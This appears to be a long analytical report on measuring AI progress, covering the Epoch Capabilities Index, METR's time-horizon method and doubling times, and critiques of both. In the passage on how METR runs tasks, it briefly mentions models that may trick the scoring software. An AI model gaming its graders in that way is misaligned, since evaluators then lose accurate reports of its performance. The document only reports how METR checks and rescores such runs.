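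Ratios of ECI scores are meaningless because the scale's zero is arbitrary. GPT-5's score is 1.19 times GPT-4's on the public index, but 1.66 times on the original scale, where GPT-5 scores 2.65 and GPT-4 scores 1.60. Both scales come from the same kind of fit, so neither ratio measures how many times more capable GPT-5 is.

### The case that capability has no scale

A more radical objection is that even the differences between scores mean little, because benchmark results only show which model is better, and the size of the gap comes from the logistic formula.

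No benchmark result can show whether capability grew by 15 points in a year or became 8 or 2.8 times as great, because all three descriptions fit the same predictions. Suppose K = 2^(ECI/5), which doubles with every five points of ECI. Rewriting the index in terms of K doesn't change the score it predicts for any model on any benchmark, but a gain of 15 points a year becomes an eightfold annual increase in K. If K doubled every ten points instead, the annual increase would be 2.8-fold.

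If scores only rank the models, "accelerating" loses its meaning too. Counting each ECI point above 127, roughly the record in April 2024, as 0.54 of a point would keep every model's rank but remove the bend in the curve. Similar rescaling can make any rising curve straight, exponential or flat towards the end.

A defender of the index can reasonably object that this last relabelling is contrived, since it would put a kink at 127 in every benchmark's curve, and the simplest explanation for a kink in all of them is a distorted scale. Requiring the same smooth shape for every benchmark rules out many odd scales. But it doesn't rule out K, whose curves are just as smooth, so it can't determine whether growth is linear or exponential. Real benchmarks also deviate from the assumed shape, for instance when guessing earns 25% or faulty questions keep the maximum below 100%.

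The choice of tests could also distort the index. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. If newer tests increasingly measure what reasoning models do well, the index will rise faster even when other abilities improve at the old rate. Epoch AI found a similar speedup, of 40% from October 2024, in METR's time horizon. But METR's tasks are mostly multi-step software problems, so the same bias could affect both measures.

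Even a perfect scale for answering test questions would not measure capability in general. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings gives their expected results against each other, and results are most of what people mean by being good at chess. But a model with twice the odds of solving a mathematics problem isn't necessarily twice as good a mathematician, or twice as useful to an engineer.

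Some comparisons hold however the scale is relabelled, because they use only the order of the scores and the models' release dates. Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model from November 2025, scored 145.1 on the index. The record had first passed that level in April with o3, so Kimi K2 Thinking was almost seven months behind the frontier.

### Tying the index to outside quantities

The usual reply to the ordinal objection is to connect the index to a quantity that has a true zero and a natural unit. Early thermometers also had arbitrary scales, but people could still use them to find the reading at which water boiled.

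Computing power is one candidate. Ho and colleagues looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family share the same methods but differ in training computation. The researchers fitted a line in which each tenfold increase in computation adds a fixed amount to ability, about 11 ECI points in one family and 7 in another. A point on the index therefore corresponds to some multiple of computing power, but the multiple varies between families, and each family has only four models. Computing power is also an input, so a model trained with twice as much is not necessarily twice as capable.

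Working time is closer to what people care about. Ho and colleagues matched ability to METR's time horizon. Their fitted formula is

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69·C − 4.58).

Under this formula, the horizon doubles with every 0.19 units of ability, or about 4.5 ECI points. The fit accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Epoch AI uses a round figure of five points per doubling, and Naam gives the same figure for the 80% time horizon. At five points per doubling, growth of 15 points a year would double the horizon every four months. The slower growth before April 2024, at 8.3 points a year, would double it about every seven months.

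The rule rests on only roughly 26 models for which Ho and colleagues had both an ability estimate and a time horizon. They used about 60% of these to fit the line and the rest to check it. Many were successive versions from the same few companies, so they provide less independent evidence than 26 unrelated models would.

ECI scores and METR horizons are only loosely related, as individual pairs of models show. The figures below are from Epoch AI's data, with horizons at 50% success.

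| From | To | ECI gain | Time horizon | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-5 | 24.2 | 5.4 to 137 minutes | 5.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | GPT-5 | 20.0 | 19 to 137 minutes | 6.9 |
| o1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.7 | 39 to 289 minutes | 2.7 |

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 have nearly identical ECI scores, yet Opus 4.5's time horizon is twice as long. Some of this gap is noise, since METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from under two hours to over twenty. Some may come from differences in the reasoning settings used for the two measures, or from Claude's particular strength in coding.

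These differences matter when someone uses the rule to estimate a horizon that nobody has measured. GPT-6 Astra scored 17 points above GPT-5. At five points per doubling, its horizon would be about 11 times as long as GPT-5's, but the other rates in the table give multiples from 5 to about 80.

Anchoring answers the ordinal objection for some claims. "The length of software task that AI can complete doubles every four months" is definite and could turn out to be false, but it is about task length, not capability. It is also most reliable within the range of the original data, where the longest horizons were a few hours. Naam reports that Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate horizons of 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful available models. But Naam argues that company records of real research tasks imply far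 shorter horizons.

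## The time-horizon measure and its results

METR's time horizon is an obvious place to look for exponential growth because it is measured in hours of human work, which are a ratio scale, unlike points on an index. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. METR has since changed some of the tasks and the testing software but kept the method.

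### From tasks to a horizon

The original study used 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. Of these, 66 were single steps lasting up to 30 seconds, which METR added to measure early models too weak for anything longer. The rest took people between a minute and 30 hours. Software scored every task.

| Example task | Human time |
|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds |
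| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a script to convert data files, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Speed up a program for testing trading strategies, aiming for a factor of 30 | 8 hours |

METR recruited professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks and used over 800 of their attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Excluding failed attempts hardly matters for the shortest tasks, where 236 of 249 attempts succeeded, but it matters more for the longer ones, where only 286 of 558 did. METR had no human times for 21 tasks, so it used researchers' estimates.

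The AI then attempts each task several times, using software that gives it tools and manages its steps. Kwa and colleagues ran each task about eight times, and METR now runs each one six times. Each run counts as a success or a failure, so on tasks with a graded score the AI has to reach a threshold based on human performance to succeed. METR's staff also look for runs in which the model may have tricked the scoring software, and rescore them if necessary.

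The next step is to fit a curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β · (log₂ h − log₂ t)).

Here p is the probability of success, t is how long the task takes a person, and h is the model's 50% time horizon. The function σ is the logistic function, which the ECI also uses, and the slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that best fit the model's successes and failures. It measures a task's difficulty by timing people, whereas the ECI estimates a benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores.

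Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6, so each doubling of task length lowers the log odds of success by 0.6. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. The task must therefore be 1.39 / 0.6 = 2.3 doublings shorter than the horizon, or about a fifth as long, which makes the 80% horizon about 12 minutes.

| Task length | Predicted success |
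|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 4 hours | 23% |
| 8 hours | 14% |

The same curve gives a 95% horizon of two minutes and a 99% horizon of 18 seconds. METR explains in the FAQ on its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

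A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon of two hours does not mean it has a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes on the original suite. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the remainder.

The horizon also isn't the time an AI spends working. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Stringing short tasks together doesn't make a longer task, either. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split the work.

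### From horizons to a doubling time

METR then fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the model's release date d:

log₂ h = a + b · d.

The slope b is the number of doublings per unit of time, so the doubling time is 1/b. For frontier models released between 2019 and early 2025, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, or just under seven months.

To see how much this depended on the particular tasks, they repeated the calculation 10,000 times on random resamples of the task families, tasks and runs, which gave a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The interval accounts for chance in the choice of tasks, but not for the possibility that software tasks in general are a poor guide to other work.

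The doubling time is more certain than any single horizon. If the suite contains tasks that are easy for AI relative to their length, all the horizons will be too long, and the trend line shifts up without changing its slope much. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside reanalysis that allowed for errors in the human times, reached a similar conclusion. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3.

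The method also depends on human completion time being a good predictor of how difficult a task is for AI. In the original data, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 83% of the variation in average success rates between tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique, also finds a strong overall relationship, but with a kink for tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes.

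### Results since GPT-3.5

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The horizons below come from that release for GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, and from Lee for GPT-3.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | About 30 seconds | |
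| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours | |

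Some of the early progress came from agents learning to recover from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed runs and found that a late-2023 version of GPT-4 had kept repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 of 31, compared with 2 of 32 for o1. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early, though it was also failing at harder tasks than GPT-4 had.

The estimates get much less reliable towards the bottom of the table. The upper bound of o3's interval is 2.7 times the lower bound, while for Claude Opus 4.6 the ratio is 13. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee points out that to estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes, and Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest in the suite.

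When a horizon is extrapolated beyond the longest tasks, small changes in success rates can change it greatly. If a model succeeds on 80% of four-hour tasks and 70% of eight-hour tasks, and the suite has nothing longer, extending the curve gives a 50% horizon of 24 hours. With 75% success on the eight-hour tasks, the horizon would be 113 hours, and with 65%, it would be 14. With 31 long tasks, a difference of five percentage points is one or two tasks. METR had also measured human times for only five of those 31, so most of their lengths were estimates.

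GPT-5.2 came out two months before Opus 4.6 and had a horizon of roughly six hours, half that of Opus 4.6. The lower end of Opus 4.6's interval is five hours, so the apparent doubling in two months could be mostly noise. Lee, writing in April 2026, thought it was impossible to tell whether the recent acceleration was real.

Claude Mythos Preview reached about the limit of what METR's task suite can measure. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes excited reactions online to the model's result of roughly 16 hours. When METR added the model to its tracker in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Unlike a percentage score, a horizon has no maximum in principle, but a suite can only measure horizons up to about the length of its longest tasks. The result of "at least 16 hours" may therefore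 reflect the suite's limits as much as the model's.

The tracker omits some frontier models. METR chooses which models to test, partly according to the risks it wants to assess, and each measurement takes at least a week or two. By the summer of 2026, METR had added no model after Mythos Preview, and it listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a published time horizon.

### The March 2026 correction

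On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, which reduced the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Regularization is a penalty that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve. Here it can affect the slope β, and a small change in slope affects the horizon most for a model that succeeds on nearly every task in the suite.

Suppose a model's results fix its success rate at 80% for 30-minute tasks. With a slope of 0.6, the curve reaches 50% at 149 minutes. If too strong a penalty flattens the slope to 0.55, the curve reaches 50% at 172 minutes, so the horizon is 15% longer even though the model hasn't completed any more tasks. For a weaker model, with many successes and many failures on either side of its horizon, the same change in slope would barely move the horizon.

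The horizons from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 in the table predate the correction, so the later ones may be somewhat too high. The effect on the trend is small. Opus 4.5's horizon is about 6.5 doublings above GPT-4's, and lowering it by 20% would remove a third of a doubling and lengthen the doubling time by about 5%.

### Slower progress at 80%

In the original study, the choice of success rate barely affected the trend. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, but they doubled every 204 days, compared with 207 days for the 50% horizons. During 2025 the two measures diverged. The figures below are from the original suite. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum comments, collects those for o3 and GPT-5, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* has those for Opus 4.5.

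| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025) | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 10.7 |

In the seven months between o3 and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon tripled while the 80% horizon grew by about a third. The formula's slope fell from about 0.63 to 0.41. Opus 4.5 sometimes completed much longer tasks, but it was hardly more reliable on half-hour tasks. A user who wanted an 80% success rate would have noticed little exponential growth that year.

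Three models are too few to establish a new trend, and the estimate for Opus 4.5 was especially noisy at the long end. Still, a claim that "the time horizon" tripled in 2025 is incomplete without the success rate.

### Which doubling time

METR's publications contain several doubling times, depending on the tasks and the starting year.

| Models included | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
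| 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days (166–240) | |
| 2019 to late 2025 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days, using old results for models before 2023 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Doubling every 196 days multiplies the horizon by 3.6 in a year, doubling every 131 days by 7, and doubling every 89 days by 17. The doubling time is shorter for later starting years, which suggests faster-than-exponential growth over the whole period. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had already described a trend of seven months "possibly accelerating to every 4 months in 2024". The two rates since 2024 have no intervals and are based on the fewest models. Kwa and colleagues had only seven frontier models for a similar period and said they had low confidence in the trend.

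Part of the speedup came from changing the tasks. On the original suite, GPT-5's horizon was 26 times GPT-4's. On the new one it was 61 times, because GPT-4's horizon fell by 35% and GPT-5's rose by 55%. The two models came out 29 months apart, so the new suite shortens the doubling time between them from 6.2 months to 4.9. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and considers the new suite an improvement. It also says the trend is somewhat sensitive to which tasks are in the suite.

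METR moved to different testing software at the same time. On identical tasks, the switch lowered GPT-4o's horizon from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 minutes and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 minutes to 164 minutes. Both changes are well within the confidence intervals, and METR attributes only a small part of the overall revision to the software.

When Kwa and colleagues applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, the horizon doubled about every 70 days from late 2023 through 2024, compared with every 143 days for 2024 models on the researchers' own tasks. Engineers estimated how long each SWE-bench task would take someone familiar with the code. Their estimates were too low for the easiest tasks, so the measured horizons of weak models are too short and the measured growth is too fast. The result therefore supports roughly exponential growth better than it supports the 70-day rate.

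The estimated doubling time also depends on the start date chosen for GPT-3.5. Going from 30 seconds to 16 hours multiplies the horizon by 1,920, or about 10.9 doublings. GPT-3.5 first came out in March 2022, about 48 months before the spring of 2026, which gives one doubling every 4.4 months. Most people date it from ChatGPT's launch that November, which leaves 40 months and gives one doubling every 3.7 months. The difference between these rates is as large as some of the accelerations that people debate.

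Both endpoints are uncertain. The original GPT-3.5 was no longer available when METR began its tests, so METR tested a substitute that OpenAI described as equivalent and gave it the original's release date. The 30-second horizon for GPT-3.5 also comes from the old task suite. If that horizon were 35% shorter on the new tasks, as GPT-4's was, time horizons would have doubled 11.5 times since March 2022, or once every 4.2 months. At the other end, a true horizon of 32 hours for Mythos Preview would add one doubling and bring the rate to about one every four months.

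If the calculation ends instead at Claude Opus 4.6, which does have an interval, the doubling time since March 2022 is about 4.5 months. The limits of that interval, 5 and 66 hours, correspond to doubling times of 5.1 and 3.6 months. Even this much uncertainty about one model changes the long-run rate only moderately, because it is spread over about ten doublings. It affects claims about the last few months far more.

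### The update of November 2026

By autumn 2026, METR needed longer tasks. On 20 November, two weeks after its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR published new measurements of public models on work relevant to AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added to their title, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

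*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage of the update. The new suite includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original, as well as more open-ended ones. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models remained weaker on tasks that require judgment than on coding.

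Newsroom America also says the original chart shows a doubling every four months. METR's original paper gave seven months for the full period, and close to four only for recent models. A doubling time quoted without the years it covers can easily be attributed to the wrong chart.

Adding longer tasks raises the ceiling that Mythos Preview had reached, but it is harder to measure how long those tasks take humans. Timing several professionals on an eight-hour task is expensive, and METR had done so for only a handful of such tasks. For work that would take weeks, researchers have to rely even more on estimates. Errors in those estimates distort the growth rate if they become proportionally larger as tasks get longer. If estimates were accurate for one-hour tasks but double the true time for 100-hour tasks, a model that progressed from the first to the second would appear to have gained one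 doubling too many.

The judgment tasks are a more fundamental change, because software can check whether a program runs but not whether a research idea is worth pursuing. In one new task, models designed AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of the evaluations useful. This account is third-hand, and a yes-or-no verdict could hide designs that came close. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

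One likely reason for the difference is how companies train the models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. This works well for code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where it may take months to see that a decision was good. Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them.

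This makes the growth claim narrower than the original chart suggested. The evidence for exponential growth comes from tasks that software can score, and nobody yet has a comparable series for tasks that require judgment. Models may be improving just as fast on those tasks from a lower starting point, or hardly at all, and a single round of tests can't show which.

Even within technical work, the horizon depends heavily on the tasks. In the same week, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that agents working on their own completed 46% of the company's two- to four-hour internal research tasks in October. METR's formula, with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.6, would predict about 81% for a three-hour task.

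## Objections to the time-horizon measure

Most critics of METR's time horizon accept that AI models have become much better at software tasks, but they dispute what the number of hours means. An objection that applies equally to tasks of every length would delay the dates forecasters predict from the trend but would not change the doubling time.

### Whose working time

*Against the METR graph* (2026), by the writer Nathan Witkin, is the most detailed attack on the human completion times. It examines HCAST, the collection that supplied most of the original tasks longer than a minute. METR recruited the people it timed mainly through its employees' professional networks. It had 286 successful attempts at 97 tasks, or about three per task, and Witkin calls generalising from so few people "unscientific in the extreme". He also objects that METR paid participants $50 to $100 an hour, so slower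 workers earned more.

The objection that hourly pay rewarded slow work is only partly right, because METR also paid bonuses for success and speed. According to Witkin, the fastest person on a task earned a bonus equal to the hourly rate times the average time everyone took. At $75 an hour, someone who wasted an hour on a task that took four hours on average would earn an extra $75 but could lose a $300 bonus. People who didn't expect to be the fastest had less reason to hurry.

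Thomas Kwa, a lead author on METR's original paper, answered critics in METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026). He concedes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the people METR timed. But leaving out failed attempts makes the times too short, since someone who gives up after five hours would have needed longer than that to finish. Using the arithmetic mean would also raise the average times by about 25%.

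Familiarity with the code makes a large difference to how long a task takes people. METR once compared how long hired workers and maintainers took on a few real issues from one of its own code repositories. tuesdaybornwhale points out in *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* that the hired workers took 5 to 18 times as long. The AI models' results matched those in the main study only when METR used the hired workers' times.

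METR accepts this limitation. Its tracker's FAQ describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor could complete in two hours. If the repository's ratios held generally, a 16-hour horizon would correspond to between 53 minutes and 3.2 hours of an experienced maintainer's time. Measured in maintainer time, the horizon would reach any given length 2.3 to 4.2 doublings later, or 9 to 17 months later if it doubles every four months. The growth rate would be the same provided that familiarity saves the same proportion of time on long tasks as on short ones, but a handful of issues in one repository is too small a sample to show whether it does.

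### Times that nobody measured

METR has no usable human time for 29% of the tasks in its current suite, including most of the longest ones, so it uses an expert's estimate. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, the writer of one task says he doesn't trust the estimates. Nobody had completed his task under timed conditions, so METR relied mainly on the hours his own tester reported, and both men earned more if that number was higher. He believes they were both honest but dislikes the incentive. He also thinks the measured times are probably slightly too short, especially for difficult tasks.

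METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), by Alexander Barry, estimates that about 80% of the experts' values for task length are within a factor of four of the true length, and that about 80% of single timed attempts are within a factor of three.

These errors tend to make horizons too long. Some tasks are among the longest in the suite only because their recorded times are too high, and models get too much credit for completing them. To estimate the effect, Barry added more random error to the task lengths, observed how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to a dataset with no error. This reduced the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours and 38 minutes, but barely changed the horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5. The method is very uncertain, and Barry could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60% for frontier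 models.

This correction would lengthen the doubling time from about 4.6 months to 5.0 between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, and from about 3.4 months to 5.5 between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, which came out six months apart. Errors in the human times could therefore explain much of the apparent speedup that winter, but not the long-run trend.

Kwa defends the long-run trend on similar grounds. The task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings, so even a twofold error at the long end would make little difference to the trend. But he reports his colleague Tom Cunningham's warning that METR could be misjudging the acceleration in 2025 because most of the longer tasks have no measured times.

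The small number of tasks is also a problem. *How to game the METR plot* (2025) points out that the best models' horizons rose from one hour to four during 2025, and the original suite had only 14 tasks in that range. METR has since added more but acknowledges that it chose them without rigid criteria.

Witkin also suspects that models had seen some of the answers. He checked 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the original study and found public solutions for 11 and public tasks for another ten. In the current suite, METR counts about 15% of tasks as public. When Barry removed them, most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5–10%, which is evidence against widespread memorisation. The exception was Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%, to about seven hours. Nearly all of that drop came from five AI research tasks, which shows that a few tasks can change a headline result by several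 hours. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and Barry suspects that the model is simply good at that kind of task.

### Does each doubling mean the same thing?

METR's formula assumes that doubling the length of a task always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They started from a version of the formula in which every system has the same slope:

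log odds of success = α − β · log₂ t.

Here α is the system's ability, β is the slope and t is the time the task takes a person. They then replaced log₂ t with f(log₂ t), where f is a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces. The curve could take almost any shape that never fell as tasks got longer. All 26 systems share the same curve, which converts the time a task takes a person into its difficulty for AI.

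Nguyen and Fithian also fitted an item-response model, which estimates each task's difficulty separately. A task's difficulty is the value of f for its length, plus one adjustment for its family and another for the task itself, so two one-hour tasks can differ in difficulty. The model also accounts for similar results across repeated runs of the same task. Systems either always succeeded or always failed on 83% of tasks, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent. Six runs on one task therefore provide much less information than single runs on six different tasks.

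The fitted curve is nearly flat for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Suppose a model succeeds on half of all three-minute tasks. With a typical slope of 0.6, METR's formula predicts that it will succeed on only 12% of 30-minute tasks, so it would need to improve a lot to reach a 30-minute horizon. But if 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult than three-minute ones, its success rate on them is already close to 50% and a small improvement is enough. Going from 30 minutes to five hours is also a tenfold rise but requires a much larger improvement.

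Nguyen and Fithian tested the new models by predicting results on task families left out of the fit. Both the spline and the item-response model did better than the straight-line version on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the three methods give nearly the same results.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth that METR observed. The method doesn't build in that growth, because it fits the horizons without using release dates. Their plot of the item-response model's ability estimates, on a suitable scale, was almost identical to METR's chart. But doublings between 2 and 30 minutes, roughly the range between GPT-4 and o1, required less improvement than later ones. There may also be another flat or steep stretch beyond 30 hours, where METR's data ends.

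### A pass mark of 50%

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praise the care that went into METR's tasks but call the vertical axis of its graph arbitrary (*The latest AI scaling graph*, 2025). The time a person takes to count the words in a passage depends mostly on the passage's length, while the time to answer a question depends on the reasoning involved and on what the person already knows. They argue that GPT-4's horizon could be 30 seconds on one reasonable set of such tasks and 20 minutes on another.

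METR's main defence is that how long humans take on its tasks predicts AI success on them well. That justifies using hours within that suite of tasks, but a different suite could give a different number of hours. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, similarly treats horizons as useful summaries of a particular benchmark that depend on the choice of human baseline, not as universal properties of a model.

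Marcus returned to the subject in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026), when Claude Mythos Preview reached a time horizon of 16 hours. He argues that a 50% success rate doesn't address reliability, which he considers the main problem with generative AI, and that nobody has data for 95% or 99% success. Kwa agrees that a 50% horizon doesn't mean people can delegate all shorter tasks to AI, since some tasks are worth automating only if AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, but it has not measured them.

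Measuring a 99% horizon would require a far larger suite. A model that attempts 30 tasks of similar length has a 74% chance of a perfect score if its true success rate is 99%, and a 21% chance if its true rate is 95%. With 300 tasks, the expected number of failures is three at the 99% rate and 15 at the 95% rate, which is a clear difference. Kwa estimates that METR would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. If each range covered a fourfold increase, going from one second to 30 hours would take roughly 2,500 tasks, compared with the present 228.

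If broken scoring made 2% of the tasks impossible, no model could pass more than 98% of them, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero. A 99% horizon calculated from METR's fitted curve would depend mostly on the curve's assumed shape.

Even the 80% horizon is sensitive to that shape. Barry altered Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better. A few failures on easy tasks had made the original curve shallower, which also raised its predicted success rate on long tasks.

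Barry found that giving every model the same slope predicted unseen results better than fitting a separate slope for each one. With a shared slope, the 50% and 80% horizons always grow at the same rate, which weakens the evidence that progress at 80% was much slower in 2025. Other reasonable curves lengthen recent 80% horizons by up to 100%. By contrast, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) concludes that METR's method makes 80% horizons about ten times too long because it doesn't account for how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty.

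### Tidy tasks

METR's tasks are automatically scored and come with clear instructions. They don't involve working with other people or AI agents, few of them penalise a single mistake heavily, and their surroundings rarely change unless the AI changes them. METR listed these differences from ordinary work in its original paper and scored the longer tasks for "messiness" on 16 factors. No model in that study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of those tasks, which Witkin argues should have been the headline result. This is a good reason not to apply the published horizons to ordinary jobs, but a low success rate in early 2025 is compatible with either fast or slow growth.

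Automatic scoring can also overstate success. METR found in March 2026, according to a summary in its *Notes*, that project maintainers would reject roughly half of recent AI agents' code changes that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified. If that proportion held for tasks of every length, a model that passed every test would have a success rate of only about 50% by the maintainers' standard. METR cautions that the agents might do better with human feedback or better prompting.

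According to Kwa, this is hard to fix because AI companies train models on the same kind of automatically scored task, so the benchmark will tend to overestimate performance on real work. Kwa adds that METR mostly picks tasks it thinks models may manage within a year or two. If those tasks come from areas where progress is unusually fast, the measured growth rate will also be too high.

### Horizons outside software

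In July 2025 METR applied its method to existing results from nine benchmarks. For some, METR had only an overall score, so it assumed the slope from its own tasks and calculated the horizon that would produce that score.

| Domain | 50% time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions, contest mathematics and programming | About 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2–6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
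| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured differently | About 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | |

METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. Computer-use results were about two years behind those for software and reasoning, possibly because models often clicked in the wrong place. In a later note, Kwa estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

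The length of a video hardly affected how hard questions about it were. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for those lasting 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but the number would mean little, because a question about a long film may need no more steps than one about a short clip. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job didn't predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. METR found this surprising, since a job's price should roughly reflect the hours it takes.

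Witkin doubts that the other domains provide independent support. In a reply on Transformer, the publication that ran his essay, he points out that many of the human times are guesses and that the tasks are just as unrealistic. *BRIDGE* (2026), which proposes predicting human times from AI results, also criticises METR's comparison for relying on strong assumptions and rules of thumb specific to each benchmark. METR itself calls the individual results noisy.

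More recent data on computer use fits METR's formula less well. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) had people time themselves on each task. Of the tasks that took more than two hours, 76% were hard for AI agents, but so were 44% of those that took less than 30 minutes. Longer tasks are still harder on average, but tasks that are quick for people can be difficult for AI if they involve reading a screen and responding to it.

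### Crashing waves and rising tides

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test of the link between time and difficulty. The MIT researchers took tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and kept those for which GPT-4 estimated that AI could save at least 10% of the time. They used GPT-5 to turn these tasks into short, self-contained scenarios, then collected answers of up to 700 words from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025.

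People with at least six months' experience in the job rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. The sample contains 60,845 ratings of answers to 12,078 scenarios, based on 6,648 tasks. The models scored 7 or more in 60% of cases, which meant that a manager would accept the work without edits.

In the "crashing waves" picture of AI progress, success falls steeply as tasks get longer, so each improvement suddenly brings a new range of task lengths within reach. With "rising tides", success depends little on length, and improvements raise it for tasks of all lengths together. Mertens and colleagues found that making a task ten times longer reduced the log odds of success by only 0.27, compared with 1.08 when they applied their method to METR's data. A 60% success rate would fall to 53% with the first figure and 34% with the second.

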